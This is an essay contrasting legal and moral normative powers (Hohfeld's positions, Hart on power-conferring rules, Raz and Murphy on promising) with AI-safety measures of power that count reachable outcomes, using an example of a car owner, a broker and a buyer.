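# Normative powers to change rights and obligations, compared with control over world states

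## Changing what happens and changing what is allowed

A normative power is the ability to change people's duties, permissions and entitlements by an act, such as promising or consenting, that law or morality recognizes as having that effect. Legal theorists and moral philosophers use the idea to explain how someone can become bound to do something, or free to do it, because somebody said so. Researchers in AI safety mostly use "power" to mean how far an agent can control what happens, and they have built formal measures that score an agent by the range of outcomes it can bring about. A small domestic example shows why such measures may not capture normative powers at all.

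A person can enter a house by breaking the door, or because the owner calls "come in" from the kitchen. He ends up in the same hall either way, but he is a trespasser in the first case and a visitor in the second. The owner's words end his duty to stay out. They don't unlock the door, and if it was already open, he could have walked in without them. Hurd, in *The Logic of Consent*, a review of Peter Westen's book of that name, describes consent as a capacity that daily turns trespasses into dinner parties.

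A passer-by who shouts the same two words from the pavement gives the guest no right to enter. *Legal Powers in Private Law* (Essert, 2015) compares a host who invites a friend to dinner with a person who persuades a neighbour to invite the friend to dinner at the neighbour's house. In both cases the friend enters rightfully. But the host changes the friend's legal position merely by communicating the intention to change it, whereas the other person has to persuade the neighbour and then wait for her to invite the friend. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls this second kind of power "influence" to distinguish it from legal power.

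### An owner, a broker and a buyer

A house with one door offers few possibilities to count, so suppose instead that an owner's car stands in a garage. A broker, who sells other people's cars for a living, holds the only keys. A buyer across town has seen the car and is willing to buy it. The car can end up in three places: the garage, the buyer's drive, or a scrapyard. So far the owner has asked the broker only to look after the keys.

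A duty is something a person must or must not do, and in cases like this one it is owed to somebody. The broker owes the owner a duty not to take the car out. The owner's side of the same relation is a claim, her entitlement that the broker leave the car where it is. eFLINT, a programming language for writing laws and contracts as executable rules, pairs every duty with a claim in this way, as van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) explain in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT*.

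A permission is the absence of a duty not to do something. The owner has permission to drive her car to the buyer's house, but the broker does not. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, the source of most of this vocabulary, called a permission a privilege. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) treats his privilege as a directed permission, one that holds towards a particular person. The owner can therefore release the broker from his duty to her not to drive the car, but if his employer has forbidden him to drive clients' cars, he still has a duty to his employer not to drive it.

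Ability is what a person can physically bring about in his current situation, whether or not he is permitted to. The broker has the keys, so he can leave the car in the garage, drive it to the buyer or drive it to the scrapyard, even without permission. The owner has permission to move the car but can't, because she has no keys.

Now the owner calls the broker and says, "You may sell the car to that buyer." The car stays where it is and the keys stay in the broker's pocket.

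| Where the broker leaves the car | Is he able to, before and after the call? | May he, before the call? | May he, after the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the garage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the buyer's drive | Yes | No | Yes, as part of the sale |
| In the scrapyard | Yes | No | No |

The call also gave the broker a normative power of his own. He can now make the buyer the car's owner, which he could not have done by driving the car.

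That power is distinct from a permission. Suppose the owner had already promised to sell the car to her cousin. She would then have a duty not to sell it to the buyer, but if she did, the sale would normally go through, and the cousin would have only a complaint against her. Van Binsbergen and colleagues distinguish ability, permission and power in eFLINT for this sort of reason, since someone can lack permission for an act and still have the power to perform it with full effect. Lindahl and Reidhav (2017), in *Legal Power*, also distinguish legal power, a normative power that law confers, from both permissibility and practical ability.

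People also change their normative situation (the duties, permissions, claims and powers they have at a given time) without exercising any power over it. If the broker reverses the car into the garage wall, he acquires a duty to pay for the damage merely by damaging a car. In a milder example that Essert borrows from Raz, moving house changes a person's legal rights and duties, but the rules stay the same and merely apply to someone who now lives at a different address. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) draws the line in terms of reasons. She defines normative powers as capacities to create reasons for action by willing or say-so, and the standard example is a promise to wash her car. She excludes reasons that arise in the way a boulder falling onto a path gives a traveller reason to swerve. Laitinen observes in *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time* that a law can give a traveller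 the same reason without any physical obstacle. If a statute closes the road, drivers have to find another route although the tarmac is clear.

Much of ordinary life depends on changes of this kind. Essert imagines a legal system in which nobody has any legal powers. People would still have a right that others not interfere with their bodies. A woman holding an apple could complain if someone snatched it, but only because snatching it would interfere with her. Nobody could acquire property or take on a duty by agreeing to it, so there would be no law of property or contract.

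### Measuring power by counting outcomes

A formal model of an agent contains states, actions and a rule for what follows from each action. A state describes the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses; for the car, it might record where the car is and who holds the keys. An action is something an agent can do in that state, such as driving to the scrapyard. The rule gives the next state for every state and choice of action, or the probability of each possible next state where chance plays a part. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a model of this sort in which a person and a robot choose their actions at the same moment. One way to measure an agent's power in such a model is to count the different outcomes that agent could bring about by choosing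 differently.

The broker can bring about three outcomes. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the number of outcomes and give the answer in bits, so two outcomes make one bit, four make two, and the broker's three make about 1.58. Empowerment, a widely used measure, is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about later states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that in a world without chance, this is the logarithm of the number of courses of events that the agent can produce and an observer can tell apart. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals instead. They define a goal as a set of states in which a person would have what she wants, and someone who can attain any one of *k* goals for certain scores the logarithm of *k*. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does not specify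 the agent's goals and defines power in terms of the outcomes, and the gambles over outcomes, among which an agent can choose.

These authors want a measure for practical reasons. Many people in AI safety expect that an AI system with almost any final goal would find power useful, and some also fear that humans will lose control to machines through a long series of small transfers. Neither worry is easy to check without a measure of how much power somebody has, and outcomes are the natural thing to count. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the first worry, finds that a leading theorem on the subject treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) states the idea most briefly: "To have power is to retain the ability to make outcomes different."

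Such a count misses the effect of the owner's telephone call. The broker can put the car in the same three places before and after the call, so he scores 1.58 bits both times. The owner has no keys and can do nothing to the car herself, so only one outcome is open to her and she scores zero bits both times. Yet she decided, by making the call, whether the broker may drive the car to the buyer and whether the buyer can come to own it. She might also have moved the car by persuading the broker to drive it somewhere, but a persuasive stranger might have done the same, and the broker would then have been in breach of his duty.

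### The argument in outline

The example suggests a general argument.

1. Normative powers change rights and duties without changing what is physically possible.
2. Option-counting measures, which score power by how many outcomes or goals an agent can reach, depend only on what is physically possible.
3. Therefore option-counting measures miss normative powers.

Each premise needs separate examination, and so does the word "miss". It might mean that the score stays the same when somebody *exercises* a power, as the broker's score did during the call, or that the score is the same whether or not somebody *has* the power. The second claim is harder to show, because it requires two situations that are physically alike but differ in who holds which powers. Laitinen discusses a reason to doubt that such pairs exist, which is that philosophers widely agree that two worlds alike in every descriptive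 detail would also be alike in what people have reason to do. He replies that the details have to include the past. Someone who promised last week to water a neighbour's flowers and someone who made no such promise may be looking at identical flowerbeds today. Likewise, the woman on the telephone owns the car because of something that happened earlier, perhaps a purchase, and a state that records only the car's location and who holds the keys leaves the purchase out.

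The first premise has support from legal philosophy. Essert holds that a person who exercises a legal power changes the legal situation without needing to change any other feature of the world, and Pruss (2022), in *Normative powers*, reports Raz as saying that the change comes about "normatively" and not "causally". Still, the owner had to make a sound, and Laitinen grants that spoken promises presumably depend on movements of air. Pruss offers an account that accommodates this, in which a person exercises the natural power of speech in a setting where doing so is part of what the new obligation consists in. So the premise has to mean that the change in rights is not one more physical effect of the sound, as a ringing in the broker's ear would be, while allowing that something physical happens.

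Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, prove a version of the first premise in a case very like this one. An owner hands goods to a broker, whose authority to sell them lapses if he becomes insolvent. If the owner has already given the instruction and the goods are still there, the insolvent broker can still physically complete the sale. They prove that, in every case their model can represent, the acts physically available to each agent do not depend on the norms in force. The proof is short because norms in the model only record who has which duties and powers and never block an act. It shows that the premise can be stated precisely and without contradiction. A modeller might still doubt whether norms and physical possibilities separate so cleanly outside the model, where a registry office may turn away a seller who lacks authority.

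The measures' definitions give the second premise some support. Heitzig and Potham describe the information behind their measure as structural rather than semantic, meaning that it comes from the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues acknowledge institutional power but set it aside "for simplicity" in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, an earlier study that tested several indices of power on simple workflows and a model of table football. But the modeller decides what goes into a state, and could include who owns the car. Heitzig and Potham also allow for people's expectations of one another, including those that come from social norms, when they work out which goals a person can attain. If the buyer would pay only a broker with authority to sell, and getting paid is one of the listed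 goals, the owner's call could change the broker's score without any physical change to the car.

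## Legal powers in Hohfeld and Hart

The owner's telephone call gave the broker a permission and a power, and many lawyers a century ago would have called both "rights". Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, tried to correct this usage. He thought that judges and scholars made mistakes because they assumed that every legal relation consists of rights and duties, and so used the word "right" for four different things. He wrote mainly for law students, but the article later influenced judges of the US Supreme Court, and Sichelman (2021), in *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, ranks it among the most-cited law articles of all time.

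Hohfeld's other complaint was that lawyers confuse legal relations with the physical and mental facts that bring them about. Legal vocabulary encourages this confusion because many of its words first referred to physical things. A man who says he has "transferred" his watch may mean that he has handed it over, or that it now belongs to somebody else although it is still on his wrist. Similarly, "power" can mean the capacity to do something or a legal power, which Hohfeld considered fundamentally different. Early lawyers found the physical and the legal hard to separate. Hohfeld quotes the historians Pollock and Maitland, who wrote that in early law a transfer of intangible rights was incomplete until the new holder had done something physical, such as turning his cattle onto the pasture or hanging a thief on the gallows.

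### The eight positions

Hohfeld arranged his basic terms by two relations rather than formally defining them, because he thought such definitions never work. Two positions are correlatives if one person's having the first amounts to another person's having the second. They are opposites if having one means lacking the other. *How to Do Things with Hohfeld* (Schlag 2015) explains that each position is another way of stating its correlative, and that it would be nonsense to say that one person has two opposites for the same act.

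| Position | Correlative: what the other person then has | Opposite: what the same person has if he lacks the position |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (Hohfeld's "right" in the strict sense) | Duty | No-right |
| Privilege (permission) | No-right | Duty |
| Power | Liability | Disability |
| Immunity | Disability | Liability |

The broker has a duty to the owner to leave the car in the garage, and she has a matching *claim* that he do so. Only she has this claim, so if the broker drives off, he wrongs her and not the buyer across town. English had no word for the position of someone who, like the buyer, has no such claim, so Hohfeld called it a no-right.

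The owner also has the *privilege* of driving the car herself, and the broker has a no-right that she leave it alone. A privilege rules out only a duty with the opposite content. If she promises her cousin to drive the car to his wedding, she has both a privilege and a duty to drive it. The two are consistent because the privilege means only that she has no duty *not* to drive it. A privilege also doesn't include a claim to other people's cooperation. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they don't agree not to interfere. He wrongs none of them if he manages to eat it, and nobody wrongs him if one of them holds on to the dish so tightly that he gets nothing.

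After the call the broker has a *power* to make the buyer the car's owner. The owner has the correlative liability, which means only that his actions can now end her ownership. She doesn't owe anybody anything yet. A liability in this sense can be welcome. Schlag points to a footnote in which Hohfeld allows for a liability to receive a benefit, and Kramer, in *Hart on Legal Powers as Legal Competences*, gives the example of a person who is liable to receive a gift from a rich and generous cousin. A passer-by, unlike the broker, has a disability with respect to the car, so it would still be hers even if he signed a sale form.

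Before the call, the broker, like the passer-by, could not end her ownership, even though he had the keys. She therefore had an *immunity* against him. (This ignores the rules that protect a buyer whom an owner has misled about a broker's authority.) The call replaced that immunity with a liability, but she kept her immunity against everybody else in town. Hohfeld describes the appointment of an agent in the same way. Constitutional rights are often immunities too. Kramer's example is the First Amendment, which gives Americans an immunity against Congress's depriving them of certain liberties.

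Ownership can be broken down into these positions. Balganesh, Sichelman and Smith, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on Hohfeld's legacy, report a proposal by Anna di Robilant and Talha Syed that four of them are essential to property: a privilege to use the thing, a claim to exclude others, an immunity from expropriation and a power to transfer. The car's owner had all four even while the broker had the keys. Hohfeld believed that every legal relation could be broken down into his eight positions. Schlag observes that Hohfeld presented this scheme without arguing for it, then used it to expose confusions in other people's reasoning. Its justification therefore depends on the confusions it clears up. Legal theorists still disagree over details, including whether correlatives are identical or merely entail one another.

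### Power as control over a legal change

Hohfeld's explanation of legal powers starts with the *operative fact*, a fact that helps to change a legal relation under the general rules of law. When two people make a contract, the operative facts include one person's offer, the other's acceptance, and the age of both. They also include negative facts, such as that the person making the offer has not withdrawn it or deliberately misled the other about something important. Once the contract exists, all these facts are in the past. Hohfeld warns against treating the signed paper as if it were still an operative fact. If one party delivered a written agreement to the other in January, it had its legal effect then, and a court that looks at the document later is looking at evidence. Burning the document would make a debt under the agreement harder to prove but would not cancel it.

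Legal relations can change without anyone choosing the change. If the owner dies in her sleep, the car passes to her heirs. Hohfeld's account of legal power concerns changes that depend on facts people control by their will. The person "whose volitional control is paramount" over those facts has the legal power to make that particular change. "Paramount" presumably means that this person makes the final decision. A clerk who types the sale form controls one of the facts, but the broker decides whether ownership of the car passes. Hohfeld presents the account as an approximation, good enough for practical purposes, and uses examples to fill in the details.

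The simplest example of a legal power is the power to abandon property. A person who leaves an old bicycle by the road, meaning to give it up, ends her own rights over it and gives everyone else the power to become its owner by taking it. Someone who leaves an identical bicycle in the same spot while she buys a newspaper changes nobody's rights over it. In a transfer, the owner ends her own interest and gives a corresponding one to a particular person.

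In Hohfeld's example of offer and acceptance, A writes to B offering to sell him a piece of land, Whiteacre, for ten thousand dollars. Once the letter arrives, B can bind both of them to the sale by posting a letter of acceptance. The same letter posted a week earlier, before the offer arrived, would have bound nobody. If the land is worth fifteen thousand dollars, Hohfeld reckons that B's power is worth about five thousand. A has the correlative liability until a reasonable time has passed or he revokes the offer, which he also has a power to do.

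The analysis also settles a puzzle about options, in which the offeror is paid to keep an offer open. Langdell, an earlier authority on contracts, had argued that nobody can make an irrevocable offer, because both parties' wills must agree at the moment a contract is made. Hohfeld replies that the offer, as a set of physical and mental events, is over as soon as the offeree receives it. The offeree then has a power and the offeror a corresponding liability. This relation is what "remains open", and the law can deny the offeror any power to end it.

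An innkeeper is in a similar position towards travellers. Hohfeld thinks he owes nobody a room until a traveller applies properly and offers payment, whereas other writers said that he has a duty to serve every member of the public. Each traveller has a power to impose the duty by applying and offering payment, and the innkeeper has a corresponding liability. He can escape these liabilities only by going out of business, so he cannot withdraw as easily as someone who has made an ordinary offer.

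Agency is the example closest to the car. A principal gives an agent the power to convey her property, to bind her to contracts or to accept payment of a debt owed to her, and takes on the matching liabilities. Hohfeld calls the word "authority" slippery because lawyers use it both for the exchange between the two people and for the legal position that results. In the car example, the telephone call was over within a minute, but the power to sell that it gave the broker could last for weeks.

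### Ability, permission and power

Hohfeld also distinguishes ability, permission and power, using an example similar to the owner's promise to her cousin. If a landowner has contracted with Y not to sell to Z, he has no privilege, as against Y, to do what a sale to Z requires, but he still has the power to sell to Z.

Each of the three can be present or absent regardless of the others, so all eight combinations can occur. In the table below, the act is always signing a document that is supposed to dispose of property. "Power" means that the signature would dispose of the property.

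| Able to sign? | Permitted to sign? | Power? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The broker after the owner's call |
| Yes | No | Yes | A broker whom the owner introduced to the buyer as her agent, and then privately forbade to sell |
| Yes | Yes | No | A boy of fourteen who writes a will, which no law forbids, though he is too young to make a valid one |
| Yes | No | No | The broker before the call |
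| No | Yes | Yes | The owner, stranded on a mountain with nothing to write with |
| No | No | Yes | The same stranded owner, if she has promised her cousin not to sell |
| No | Yes | No | The boy of fourteen, stranded on the mountain |
| No | No | No | The broker before the call, stranded on the mountain |

In the second row, the sale normally binds the owner because she led the buyer to believe that the broker could sell, which leaves her with a complaint against the broker. The third row is the reverse, since the boy has done nothing wrong but his will is a *nullity*, a failed attempt to exercise a power, which changes no one's rights.

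Hohfeld's description of a legal power as volitional control over the operative facts is better read as conditional. The owner stranded on the mountain has the power to sell her car because her signature *would* transfer it if she managed to produce one. On a literal reading, it is not obvious that she has that power, because she can't produce a signature. But lawyers would not say that she had lost it, and nobody needs to give it back to her when she comes down. Hohfeld's distinction between legal and physical power also makes little sense unless a person can have the first without the second.

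Ability is the same throughout the first four rows, although a signature disposes of property in only two of them.

### Hart on rules that confer powers

Hohfeld lists power and duty as separate positions, but this does not prove that one cannot be explained by the other. A sceptic could say that the broker's "power" to sell means only that, if he signs, certain people will have certain duties. A formal model of the sale would then need to record only the duties and the events that trigger them. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against this kind of reduction. In *The Variety of Laws*, the third chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he disputes the view that every law is an order backed by a threat, which the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin had made famous. Kramer notes that Austin could find room for permissions, since a sovereign can withdraw an order, but that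 his theory had no place for powers.

Criminal law fits Austin's picture fairly well. A statute against assault forbids an act, whatever people want, and attaches a punishment. The rules about wills, contracts and marriages are different. Nobody has to make a will. The English Wills Act of 1837 requires two witnesses, and someone who finds only one has failed to make a valid will, but has not committed an offence or broken a duty. Hart says such rules provide people with "facilities for realizing their wishes". Some specify who may use the facility, typically sane adults. Others specify how to use it, for example in writing, and others limit what people can create with it.

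Public officials rely on rules of the same kind. Hart's example is a 1959 statute that let English county courts try disputes over land with an annual value of up to £100. A judge who tried a case about more valuable land committed no offence, though a separate rule could have made it one. For the sake of public order, his decision bound the parties until a higher court quashed it, whereas a badly witnessed will is invalid from the start. The higher court would quash the decision even if he had been right about the law and the facts, because he had no power to make it.

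Legislatures give the clearest example of the difference between rules that confer powers and rules that impose duties. When a bill passes by the required majority, the members who voted for it have not "obeyed" the majority rule, and those who voted against it have neither obeyed nor disobeyed it. Bulygin generalizes the point in *The Notion of Efficacity*, arguing that people can obey only rules that establish obligations or prohibitions, and that they use rules that confer powers. Kramer explains the difference by whether a requirement depends on what the person wants. A legislator must follow the voting procedure only if she wants to vote for a bill, whereas a motorist in a one-way street must drive in the permitted direction even if he would rather drive in the other.

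### Nullity and punishment

Hart considers two ways of defending the view that law consists of orders backed by threats. One is to treat nullity as a kind of punishment. For example, a person may go to court over a written promise made to him and learn that it does not count as a contract because he gave nothing in return and the document has no seal. On this view, the prospect of such disappointment moves people to follow the rules about contracts, just as the prospect of prison moves them to follow the criminal law.

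Hart first replies that nullity often isn't unpleasant. A defendant being sued on a contract will be delighted to learn that he was too young to be bound by it. Hart regards this as a minor objection, which an ingenious opponent could get round.

Hart puts more weight on the purpose of punishment, which is to discourage something. Contract law declines to enforce informal promises between friends, but it does not aim to stop friends from making them. Nor does a legislature use the majority rule to deter its members from proposing unpopular bills. Hart compares such rules to the scoring rules of a game. If failing to score were a punishment, the scoring rules would be an attempt to eliminate every move except kicking goals or making runs, even though passes, tackles and saves are essential to football.

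Kramer thinks Hart overstates this point. When the law refuses to recognize a contract with a child or someone of unsound mind, it does so partly to discourage adults from exploiting such people, and in those cases nullity works much like a sanction. Hart could have conceded this and kept his conclusion, because he only needed to show that many conditions on exercising powers have no such aim.

Hart's remaining reply does not depend on anybody's aims. Without the punishment, the law against assault would still contain an intelligible rule that people must not assault one another. But if a will were valid whether it had two witnesses, one or none, there would be no rule requiring witnesses. Similarly, if a ball that missed the goal still scored, the game would have no scoring rule. Nullity is therefore part of the power-conferring rule itself, whereas a punishment is added to a rule that could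 exist without it. Kramer judges this the more powerful argument, and his concession does not affect it, because even where nullity deters an exploiter, the rule about capacity would not exist without nullity.

### Powers as conditions of duties

The other rescue keeps the ordinary meaning of "sanction" and denies that power-conferring rules are complete laws. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen took this idea furthest. He held that, strictly speaking, there is no law against murder, only a law directing officials to punish people who commit it. In his view, all real laws have the form "if such-and-such happens, apply this sanction", and the rule that a will needs two witnesses is just one of many conditions in an instruction to courts. For example, if a will has two witnesses and leaves a legacy, and the executor refuses to pay it, then the court must apply sanctions to the executor.

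A milder version, which Kramer attributes to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, keeps the ordinary understanding of criminal law, in which citizens have a duty not to murder. It treats only power-conferring rules as conditions, so the witness rule is part of a longer rule that executors must carry out wills that meet certain requirements.

Hart accepts that lawyers could rewrite the law in either way, but he objects that Kelsen's version makes punishing offenders look like the main purpose of criminal law. In his view, its main purpose is to tell people how to behave so that nobody needs to be punished. The rewriting also hides the difference between a fine and a tax. Both may take fifty pounds from a person who does a certain thing, but only the fine implies that he should not have done it.

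Hart returns to games here and imagines a theorist of cricket or baseball who claims that all the rules are really instructions to officials. On this theory, the rule about runs tells the scorer when to record one. Someone who learned the game this way could perhaps keep an accurate scorebook, but would have no idea why the batsman was running.

The milder version allows that citizens have duties, but it still describes the law only from the side of the people who bear them. Hart asks his readers to look at a power from the side of the person who uses it. Without powers a citizen could only carry duties that others had laid on her. With them she becomes a "private legislator" within the range of her own contracts and wills. (The general idea of viewing rules from a participant's side, which Hart calls the internal point of view, has a large role elsewhere in his theory.)

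Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher who wrote a book on Hart, later defended a subtler form of reduction. He held that the rule behind promising, which Hart treated as conferring a power, is a fairly simple rule that obliges people to act in a certain way if they have said the right words in the right circumstances. Because the speaker controls whether this condition is met, the same rule also confers a power. MacCormick still rejected the idea that nullity is a sanction, and he did not want to revive Austin's theory.

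Kramer has two objections to this. First, he says that a conditional obligation is not yet an obligation. A woman who has promised nothing has no promissory duties, only a liability to acquire them if she makes a promise. Second, many powers create permissions, immunities or further powers rather than obligations. For example, the owner's call gave the broker a permission and a power but left him free to do nothing.

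The first objection is correct, but MacCormick can adopt the word "liability" and leave the rule as he stated it. The second refutes the claim that every power-conferring rule imposes an obligation, but not the broader strategy of treating powers as conditions of duties. A permission is the absence of a duty, so a rule under which owners can permit others to drive their cars is also a rule that nobody may drive another person's car unless the owner has agreed. A power to create powers can be treated the same way, with a longer list of conditions. Kramer himself emphasizes that Hart opposed the fragment theory because it obscured the social functions of powers, not on logical grounds.

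Reducing powers to conditional duties still lets us work out who owes what to whom. A programmer could store the law of sale as a list of such duties, and the program would give the correct answer after every telephone call and signature. It could even find powers by searching for acts that would change the answer. But the list would include both the rule that a person who signs a certain form must hand over the car and the rule that a person who dents the car must pay for the repair. A person can satisfy either condition at will, and the form of the rules doesn't show that people sign in order to acquire the duty, while almost nobody dents a car for that reason.

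### Assault and moving house

Hohfeld's definition has the same difficulty. His own article contains a good example, though he uses it to illustrate operative facts. When X threatens Y and puts him in fear of bodily harm, Y immediately loses his duty not to use force on X and gains the privilege of defending himself. X had volitional control over the threat that caused this change. If legal power is volitional control over a legal change, then X had a legal power to release Y from a duty, much as the owner had a power to release the broker, and X exercised it by threatening Y. Kramer accepts that this follows from Hohfeld's broad conception. Under it, wrongdoers exercise powers to make themselves liable to arrest and to give officials the power and the permission to arrest them.

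Raz thought the definition needed narrowing for this reason. Murphy reports in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All* that Raz gave assault and moving house as counterexamples. The width of the definition also affects the argument about formal measures. On Hohfeld's account, a man in a street of shop windows has a separate legal power for each pane he could break, so a count of his legal powers would largely be a count of acts he could be sued for. Breaking a window also changes the world as well as the man's duties, so an ordinary count of physical outcomes would already include it. The claim that such counts miss normative powers is therefore interesting only for acts whose legal effect isn't a by-product of a physical one.

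Hart's notion of power was narrower than Hohfeld's, but he never defined its limits exactly. His description of power-conferring rules as "recipes for creating duties" does not define them either, since a rule about paying for broken windows is also a recipe for creating a duty. Lindahl and Reidhav list the phrase among several attractive characterizations that are too broad or too imprecise to serve as definitions.

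Kramer suggests two ways of making Hart's notion more precise. One is to count only powers that people are normally better off having. That excludes the "power" to get oneself arrested. It less clearly excludes moving house, since being able to come under another town's rules is arguably an advantage.

The legal theorist Visa Kurki looks at the role of intention. For Kurki, a person has a legal competence if she can perform an act with the intention of producing a certain legal effect, and if that intention is one of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, with none of them redundant. A man who moves across a county boundary to pay less tax exercises no competence, because he would pay the same tax if he had moved for the sea air. The same goes for someone who dents a car on purpose in order to owe its owner money. An actor who signs a sale form on stage, by contrast, sells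 nothing, because he did not sign in order to sell.

Kramer expects the two tests to identify the same powers in practice, though moving house seems to pass the first and fail the second. Kurki's test also has a difficult case. Courts often hold people to what their signatures appeared to mean, and the signer's actual intention may then be as redundant as the taxpayer's. Raz instead distinguishes legal powers by the law's reasons for giving an act its effect.

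## Where the power to promise comes from

Raz first set out his test in 1972, in a published exchange with MacCormick. Murphy found no earlier use of the phrase "normative power". Under the test, an act exercises a legal power only if lawmakers gave it its legal effect partly because they could expect that people would generally do it only when they wanted that effect. Signing a will passes because almost nobody signs one except to decide who inherits their property, and this is part of why the signature has that effect in law. Assault and moving house, Raz's counterexamples to Hohfeld's definition, both fail. Assault makes a person liable for compensation and moving to a new town makes them liable for its taxes, but lawmakers didn't expect people to do these things only when they wanted those liabilities.

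Raz later gave a shorter version, on which an act exercises a power only if the reason for recognizing its effect on rights and duties is that it is desirable for people to be able to produce that effect when they want to. This excludes the same two cases, because the rules in them don't exist to give people a way of becoming liable. Courts make attackers pay because victims need compensation, and towns tax newcomers because newcomers use the roads.

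The two versions can give different results, though Raz apparently thought them equivalent. Many people have children for reasons unrelated to acquiring a parent's duties, so becoming a parent fails the first test. It might pass the second, if parents have those duties because it is good for people to be able to take them on by having a child. Lewinsohn (2024), in *The ‘natural unintelligibility’ of normative powers*, notes that Raz accepted this possibility for his final definition, which also depends on desirability. Lewinsohn regards it as a defect, because parents don't acquire their duties by declaration.

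### From law to morality

Legislators and judges have already given many acts legal effects, and in law the test only picks out which of those acts exercise powers. It doesn't matter whether the lawmakers chose well. In Murphy's example, a university dean has the power to suspend students for protesting in the library if the university's rules give it to her, even if a faculty committee would use it better.

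No legislature decides what a promise between friends does, so there are no lawmakers' reasons to examine. Hart assumed that accepted social rules took the legislature's place. Raz wanted the idea to cover moral rules that may hold whether or not anybody follows them, so he looked to the reasons that justify those rules. On this account, a promise exercises a moral power because the reason it binds is that it is good for people to be able to bind themselves.

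Raz also needed to say what a person does when she promises without using an accepted formula. On his definition, which Watson adopts in *Promises, reasons, and normative powers* (2009), she communicates an intention to take on an obligation by that very communication. Suppose the car's owner promises her cousin to drive him to his wedding. She lets him know that she means to put herself under an obligation to drive him, and to do it by telling him so. Raz thought stock phrases such as "I promise" made this easier but were not necessary.

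The reason she acquires is what Raz calls content-independent. It depends on her having given her word, whatever the merits of the drive. In Watson's example, someone has promised to return a book by Friday. The lender may need the book on Friday, but that would be a separate reason to return it.

Raz's argument that people have this power can be stated in three lines.

1. It is desirable that people can bind themselves, and give rights to others, by communicating an intention to do so.
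2. If a power does not depend on a social practice, its being desirable is enough for it to exist.
3. Therefore people can bind themselves in this way, whether or not their society has a practice of promising.

Few people would dispute the first premise. For example, a cousin who has been promised a lift can stop looking for a taxi. The second premise is far more contentious, and Raz built it into his definition of a normative power. In a late paper, he said the definition takes the justification of such powers "to be sufficient for their existence". Murphy traces this pattern of argument back to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who held that natural law requires people to keep promises because they needed a way to oblige themselves and no other natural means was conceivable.

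The legal scholar Donald Regan accused Raz of arguing that something is so because it would be good if it were. Raz replied that moral philosophers often argue this way, within limits. He gave the example that if people have a duty to give to charity, they will give, and it is good that they give, so, other things being equal, they have the duty. Murphy points out a gap in this reply, which is that people give because they *believe* they have a duty, and they can believe this when they have no duty or fail to believe it when they do.

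Chang reports another defence, that Raz understood rational agency as responding to values, so rational beings have the powers it is good for them to have. She doubts that anyone could apply this standard. Raz counts the bad uses of a power along with the good ones, and people could abuse promises so widely that the power to promise was no longer desirable on balance. Nobody can know in advance how people will use a power, so nobody could know whether it exists. This is a serious difficulty for anyone trying to list people's powers, but Raz could accept it and still hold that people have whatever powers are in fact desirable.

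### Hume and the legislator

David Hume agreed with Grotius that people need a way of obliging themselves, but thought they could have one only after a convention of promising had developed. He compared the idea of willing an obligation into existence to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that bread becomes the body of Christ when a priest consecrates it. Lewinsohn separates two of Hume's claims that later readers have often treated as one. The first is that without a convention a promise would be unintelligible, so nobody could make one. The second is that even if people could make promises without a convention, they would have no moral obligation to keep them.

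Murphy argues for something close to the second claim. In his view, Raz's second premise treats morality as if a legislator had enacted it. Legislators considering a law of contract should ask what will happen if people generally keep their agreements, because they can pass the law and have courts enforce it. Somebody deciding whether to keep a promise has no such influence over everyone else, so the benefits of a world in which everybody keeps promises don't determine what she should do in the actual one. Murphy makes the same objection to rule consequentialism, the theory that people ought to follow whichever rules would do the most good if everyone accepted them.

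A defender of Raz might try to find a benefit to the two people concerned rather than to society. Murphy tests this with two farmers. On Sunday, Kurt and Bert agree that Kurt will help with Bert's harvest on Monday and Bert will help with Kurt's on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew is free on Tuesday, so he tells Bert that the deal is off. Bert has not yet done any work or turned down other help, and he is no worse off than he was that morning. If Kurt had to keep his word, he would do a day's work in exchange for help he no longer needs. Murphy sees no sense in which it is desirable for both men for Kurt to still be obligated. But people normally think promises bind in such cases, so he concludes that the value of promising must lie in the general practice.

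One could answer that we should judge by the farmers' situation when they made the deal. Neither knew about the nephew then, and each had reason to want the other to be able to commit himself. That seems right, but it only shows that the power to promise would have been useful to them. We still need Raz's second premise to conclude that the power was real.

Murphy contrasts promises with an obligation that he thinks needs no convention. In an example of MacCormick's, Macdonald lowers a rope from a cliff to Jones, whom the tide is about to trap. Jones waits for the rope instead of running along the beach to a path. Macdonald must now hold on, because letting go would harm Jones. He would have this obligation even if they were the last two people alive. But Macdonald hasn't exercised a normative power, because his obligation comes from how he affected Jones's chances of escape and didn't require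 him to declare anything.

This comparison helps Murphy explain the hardest fact for his view, that breaking a promise seems to wrong the promisee. He replies that people usually rely on promises, and that someone who has relied on one has a complaint like Jones's. When nobody has relied on the promise, he denies that breaking it morally wrongs the promisee. So if the owner decides not to drive her cousin, who had made no plans around her offer, she breaks a useful social rule but doesn't wrong him. Many people will find this harder to believe than Raz's second premise.

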